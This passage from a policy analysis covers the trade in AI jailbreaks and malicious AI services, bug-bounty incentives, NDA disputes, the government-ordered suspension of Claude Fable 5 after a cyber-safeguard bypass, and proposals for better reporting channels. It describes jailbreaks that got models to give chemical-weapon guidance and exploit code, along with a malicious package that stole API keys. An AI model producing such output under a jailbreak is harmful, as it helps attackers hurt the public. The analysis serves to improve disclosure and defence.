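Some of the best evidence of actual sales comes from an early academic study, in which Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington identified 212 malicious AI services. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of the study, reports that one service earned more than $28,000 in two months. At that rate, its operator could have taken in as much as Anthropic's current top bounty in two and a half months. A bounty pays only once for each technique, while a successful service can keep earning, although its operator has to pay for the models.

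Lin's team tested more than 200 of the services on malicious code, phishing e-mails and phishing websites. For each task, at least one service produced usable output that evaded detection at least 67% of the time, but most managed less than 30%. The researchers then asked nine services to write programs that exploit particular flaws. None of the 22 working programs aimed at a call-centre system succeeded. Of the 39 aimed at a deliberately vulnerable training website, seven launched successful attacks, but not against the flaws the researchers had specified.

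Those services ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Current models are far better at programming, so the results are weak evidence of what a buyer would get today. The revenue figure also dates from when criminal chatbots were a novelty.

| Product | Price | Tested by the observers? | Evidence of sales | Could the seller have claimed a bounty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for Claude and other models (ZeroFox, June 2026) | None given | No test reported | Offer only | Only if they worked on biology and the developer admitted the seller |
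| Two WormGPT versions (The Record, 2025) | Typically €60–100 a month | Yes | Offers only | No |
| Kriminal (ThreatDown, 2026) | Free to $99 a month | Yes, code and chatbot | Seller's own user figures | No, for the Grok jailbreak |
| Xanthorox (Ciancaglini and Sancho, 2025) | $300 a month | Yes | None reported | No, if it ran on Gemini |
| Trim's scanner (Maor, June 2026) | Free for 50 testers | No test reported | None reported | No |
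| Resold Claude keys (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) | $4 | No test reported | Trim says he bought one | No, a key is not a jailbreak |
| 212 malicious services (*AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*) | Less than typical malware | Yes, more than 200 | One earned over $28,000 | Unlikely, few bounties covered jailbreaks |

Buyers also get cheated. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services that take entry fees of a few dozen dollars. Lin and colleagues couldn't use five of the services they found, because the operator had blocked them or the service was a fraud. Criminal forums have arbitration sections for complaints, but a customer who lost $30 to an anonymous Telegram account may not file one.

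In the most ambitious scheme, the operators of a website using the WormGPT name sought investors for a new model without restrictions. They claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 people, or over $20,000 each on average. Ciancaglini and Sancho, who found the site, doubted the figure. The operators may have invented it to make the project look successful.

Fraudsters can also steal users' access keys and payment card details. In June 2026 Amazon's security scanner identified a malicious program called "jailbreak-code", according to *MAL-2026-5543* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. Its author presented it as a tool for AI developers. When users entered their access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or other services, the program secretly sent them to its author, along with any payment card details. Some of the stolen keys on the market may come from people who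 were looking for a jailbreak.

This level of fraud is one reason to distrust advertised prices, because buyers who expect to be cheated will offer less. Someone with a valuable jailbreak would probably look for a buyer privately instead.

Security companies also have a reason to make the trade sound alarming, since most of those behind these observations sell protection against the threats they describe. ZeroFox concluded from a handful of posts that jailbreak offers pose significant security concerns. ThreatDown wrote that criminals can get "frontier" AI for $12.99 a month, although the code it examined listed Grok 3, which is older than the Grok 4.5 that FAR.AI tested. The same page promotes a report with the warning that readers have six months to prepare.

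That doesn't make the observations false. The code and chatbots that ThreatDown and Cato examined are good evidence of how the services work. Several companies published findings that make the threat look smaller. Rapid7 said the prices it reported were only indicative and that some services were overpriced copies of public models. Sophos described criminals who doubted that AI was much use to them. These claims are more credible because they don't help the companies sell anything.

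Large counts of forum posts can make the evidence on sales look stronger than it is. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) analysed more than 7,400 posts that mentioned AI models and tools. A post that asks whether a jailbreak works, or repeats a news story about one, adds to that total just as a sale would.

### Who the sellers are

Investigators usually know only a seller's username and language. The original WormGPT is an exception, because the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator. Ciancaglini and Sancho cite a report that the person behind Xanthorox had fallen out with partners in one of the groups using the WormGPT name. That makes him sound more like an entrepreneur in the criminal AI business than a researcher disappointed by a bounty.

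The sellers' skills don't show whether they are security professionals. Trim knew how to build a scanner, which security professionals can do, but so can many criminals. Sophos found forum members asking each other for help with basic setup, while more experienced users shared prompts and advice. Sellers need to know only a little more than customers like these.

Some skilled people may be working for criminals rather than selling jailbreaks themselves. Since the start of 2026, Sophos has seen more advertisements for AI specialists. Some sought prompt engineers and came from people who had previously recruited programmers and fraudsters. Cato's researchers also found signs that criminals were hiring AI experts to build uncensored models. A security researcher could take such a job anonymously, and the employer would sell the work under its own brand.

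The customers may also include security professionals. ThreatDown reports that WormGPT is now advertised as an "Ethical Hacking AI" and considers the label camouflage. It probably is, but Anthropic's safeguards do block some legitimate security work, and a professional in a hurry might pay for a way round them. Finding such a customer would not mean that professionals were supplying the jailbreaks.

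None of the sellers that ZeroFox, Maor and Sophos describe claims to have tried a bounty first, and for most of the products no bounty existed. These cases are therefore not evidence that low rewards pushed the sellers into the market. A bounty that covered fraud or hacking might attract some of them, but that would mean changing what developers pay for rather than raising existing rewards.

### Researchers selling to brokers

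There appears to be no publicly documented case of a security researcher selling a jailbreak or an exploit in AI software to a broker instead of reporting it. A systematic search of court records, developers' risk reports and interviews with jailbreakers might find one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want better reporting channels and would have good reason to cite such a case, but they mention black-market sales only as an incentive that Anthropic has warned about.

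None of the nearest known cases is a clear example of a researcher selling a model vulnerability. Peter Williams stole the exploits he sold, and prosecutors did not describe them as AI exploits. The US Treasury alleged that his buyer was interested in AI applications, but it did not identify a researcher who supplied anything. Trim seeks criminal buyers and may not have sold anything yet.

A private sale could easily stay hidden. Williams's sales became public because of a prosecution, but where selling a jailbreak isn't a crime, no trial would reveal the sale. A developer that learned of a sale could also block the technique without telling anyone.

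How much the absence of cases means depends on how often such sales would come to light. The probabilities here are invented:

| Secret sales so far | Chance that none is public, if each has a 5% chance of exposure | Chance that none is public, if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

If each sale had a 5% chance of exposure, the lack of any public case would be strong evidence against 100 sales but would barely count against ten. At 1%, even 100 sales could easily have stayed hidden. The calculation also assumes that sales are exposed independently of one another. If dozens went through one broker, they could all stay secret because the broker was careful, or all become public because one employee talked.

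The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against a large, open trade than against occasional private sales. If many researchers were routinely offering jailbreaks to brokers, some would probably have complained about the prices, boasted, or reported a rival by now. But an occasional private sale could leave no trace, and even one sale of a universal jailbreak for biology or hacking might matter.

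## Why some researchers do not report, and proposals for better channels

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have reasons other than a sale for not reporting it. They may not know where to send it, may refuse to sign an NDA, or may have written to the developer and heard nothing back. Higher bounties would do little about any of these problems.

### What bug hunters want and what they complain about

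Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, studied people who look for ordinary software bugs. They asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their choices, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 to learn the reasons.

The researchers turned the ratings into scores that can be compared within each group of factors. The chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Among the benefits, money scored 0.191 and altruism 0.062, so a hunter would rate money higher about 75% of the time (0.191 ÷ 0.253).

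| Benefit | Score | Complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing replies | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | Limits on publishing, including NDAs | 0.041 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | Legal threats | 0.028 |

Money is the main attraction for bug hunters, but their most serious complaint is that some companies don't answer. Hunters would rate this as a worse problem than restrictions on publishing about three times in four. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something mattered more to them than money, and one reported bugs whether or not anyone paid.

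The low score for NDAs is weak evidence about people who stay away because of them. Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the 159 by contacting hunters who already had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and they acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't. Ordinary hunters can also tolerate one secretive programme because so many others publish bug reports. Eighteen interviewees said they learned by reading disclosed bugs, which newcomers to the private jailbreak bounties can't do.

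### What is known about jailbreakers

In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about the harm these models could do. Some were paid professionals, and one hoped to be hired.

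Many of the 28 jailbreakers in the study by Inie and colleagues mentioned the recognition they got for sharing what they found. By contrast, the bug hunters in the study by Akgul and colleagues rated reputation among the least important benefits. If jailbreakers care more about recognition, they lose more from a permanent NDA than bug hunters do. The difference may also come from the method, because Inie and colleagues asked directly about outside rewards and chose people who were already posting their jailbreaks publicly.

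That choice makes the interviews nearly useless for learning about sellers. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviews also took place before any leading developer had announced a bounty for jailbreaks, so no participant could have turned one down.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a larger survey of chatbot users, found that 168 men and 60 women, about a quarter of the sample, had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. They gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, exploring what the chatbot could do, and getting specific information. Money was not among them, but few of these people had likely found anything a developer would pay for.

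There appears to be no published survey of why people who find serious jailbreaks report, keep or sell them. Without one, nobody can say how many more people would report jailbreaks if bounties were higher.

### Reports that go unanswered

Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found a universal jailbreak for one of xAI's models in October 2025. The company's bug bounty excluded problems with model behaviour, so he e-mailed his finding to the safety address xAI gave for them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, his message included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

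xAI, now called SpaceXAI, may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling him. But he had no way of knowing, and a finder who gets no answer can't tell whether it would be safe to publish.

Gleave has better access to developers, because FAR.AI tests models for several of them and he knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. One was a thumbs-down button, which gave them no acknowledgement and no way to explain how they had produced the answer.

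Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a developer records that it knew about a danger, people harmed later could use the record to show negligence. This is plausible, but there is no evidence that it was xAI's reason, and an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report may not help in court, since the automated reply shows that the message arrived.

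Their broader claim, that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer, is too strong, because Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Chemical weapons are outside the form's current scope, so it wouldn't have suited a jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's even if that jailbreak had worked on Claude. The form also doesn't cover flaws in other companies' models.

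Hobbyists won't send many reports through a channel that even experts overlook. Two specialists left the form out of their account, and when Longpre and colleagues talked to researchers who study AI flaws, many didn't know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The dispute over NDAs

If a jailbreak leaks before the developer has blocked it, anyone who reads it can use it. Participants in private bounties may also see unreleased safeguards, dangerous test questions and the model's answers. An answer that would help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after the jailbreak stops working, which is a good reason to keep some material secret permanently.

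That case doesn't justify keeping secret that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's NDAs cover these facts too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also point out that the NDAs don't clearly allow a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

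Some people refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology challenge but thought an NDA in that field was "a lot to ask". Most of the reactions on the forum were critical, though a few comments aren't enough to estimate how many capable people stayed away. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay.

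A time limit on secrecy, as in coordinated disclosure, would give the developer time to fix the jailbreak before it becomes public and a reason to fix it quickly. The usual 90 days would be ample for most jailbreaks if Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within days, as it expects, though developing new kinds of defence might require an extension.

However, publishing the full text of a jailbreak does less good than publishing the details of a software bug. Customers who hear about a bug can install the patch or switch off the product, but a chatbot's users have nothing to install. The text may still work on other models, too.

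Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a narrower NDA. Harmful answers and full prompts would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers immediately. A skilled attacker might still learn something from a general description, but that risk seems reasonable in exchange for letting outsiders check whether developers fix what people report.

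Anthropic already accepts much of this for cyber jailbreaks. Its channel for reporting them in Claude Fable 5 requires no NDA, lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and lets them tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of outside pressure, after an alleged cyber jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model.

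### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make it less likely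 that the finding came up by chance. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials.

The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. A formal order followed at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

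Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it. It said the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would not have acted if it had fixed the problem or paused access.

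On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail it had left out of its first statement. Anthropic had since given the same task to at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new, and Anthropic's draft severity scale would presumably put it at the bottom. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Moussouris read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask, but Anthropic had shown her the report. The government has not published evidence that would let anyone check its account.

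Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, which led to more refusals of harmless coding and debugging requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to some new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

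Amazon easily got its report read, but there was no agreed scale or independent judge to settle the argument over how serious the finding was. Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak got an automated reply, while a much narrower one led to a worldwide shutdown within days of the model's release. The two cases involved different developers, but the reporter's identity seems to have mattered at least as much as the report's content.

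The episode could also make developers more secretive. If a minor jailbreak can get a product pulled from the market, a company has a stronger reason to make finders sign NDAs before they talk to anyone else. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, since it knows of no safeguard that resists every jailbreak.

### Legal exposure

Developers' usage policies forbid seeking harmful output, so testers can lose their accounts before they have anything to report. Fable 5 users are even more likely to be noticed, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

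Safe harbour helps only if it covers what the tester did. Many companies offer it as part of a security programme that excludes jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may then not cover jailbreak testing. People admitted to the private bounties have permission to test, but someone working alone has to guess whether they are protected.

In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Developers have adopted this proposal only in part, through limited safe harbours in their security rules. No such promise appears to cover jailbreak testing at every major developer.

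Bug hunters ranked safe harbour fourth among ten benefits of bounties, but ranked legal threats second from last among 16 complaints. They probably worry less about legal threats because safe harbour already protects them. Jailbreakers who lack this protection might answer differently.

A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime whatever the reason, so someone who gets a model to produce one may commit an offence by saving it as evidence. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave guidance on this.

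Extending safe harbour to jailbreaks would cost developers little money, but it would make enforcement harder, because people with bad intentions would claim to be testing. A developer could limit the problem by protecting only testers who report what they find within a few days. The change would help people who want to report but are afraid to, though it would offer nothing to those who have already decided to sell.

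### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that addresses the confusion over where to send a report. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try the tool on real flaws they had found.

Finders first classify the problem, and the tool then shows only the questions that apply. It requires six answers, while the existing systems require between 4 and about 20. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. Finders can download the report and handle everything themselves, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. They can also stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems allowed.

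Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that reports can go directly to CERT's coordination centre. For ordinary software, CERT contacts the affected vendors, helps arrange fixes and a period of secrecy, and then publishes an advisory. A finder whose emails go unanswered would have the support of an experienced organisation, and the developer could not keep the flaw secret indefinitely. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and developers can still choose not to engage.

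Making reporting easier also makes it easier to send invalid reports. If one in 20 reports were valid, roughly curl's rate in 2025, and each report went to five developers, the developers would together carry out 100 checks for every real flaw. If CERT checked each report before passing it on, the number of initial checks would fall to 20, but CERT would need staff who understand jailbreaks.

Each extra recipient also makes a dangerous prompt more likely to leak. If six recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. For a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, it would be safer to tell most recipients only that the flaw exists and give the full prompt to those who need it to fix the flaw.

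FLARE-AI would mainly help people who already want to report. It doesn't pay them, and it can't release anyone from a signed NDA. It might persuade a few hobbyists to report jailbreaks that they now post on social media because they know of nowhere else to send them.

### A clearing house that grades and pays

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do more than forward reports. It would work in four steps:

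1. It would accept jailbreaks all year round from people whose identity it had checked.
2. It would grade them on a common scale, with outside specialists to judge the model's answers.
3. It would alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline for fixing the flaw.
4. After the deadline, it would help the finder publish, pay him from a fund that the developers had contributed to, and release statistics on each model.

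Independent grading would remove one of the finder's biggest uncertainties, because the company whose safeguards failed would no longer decide alone how serious the failure was. It might also have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, although the government could have overruled any grader. As a first step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. This is much cheaper than creating a new organisation, but a biology rubric would have to be vague enough not to reveal what a good weapon recipe contains.

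A common fund would also let companies split the bounty for a jailbreak that works on several of their models, which no single company has a reason to pay in full. If, hypothetically, five developers each contributed $20,000, the finder would receive $100,000, twice OpenAI's current reward.

The clearing house would hold one of the world's most valuable collections of working jailbreaks. Peter Williams stole exploits from a defence contractor's secure network, so a small non-profit would have to expect similar attempts. It would also depend on money from the companies it graded, which could give them influence over its grades. That influence would be easier to see if the clearing house published every case in which a developer overruled a grade, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for appeals.

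The clearing house is the proposal most likely to draw people away from a sale, because it would pay finders whom existing bounties exclude. Under the earlier assumptions about the finder's choice, someone barred from every bounty gains by selling at any price above $20,000. A 50% chance of a $100,000 reward would raise that threshold to $120,000. Operators of jailbroken chatbots would probably carry on as before. Sellers who depend on anonymity would have to give it up to report, because the clearing house would check their identity before accepting a report.
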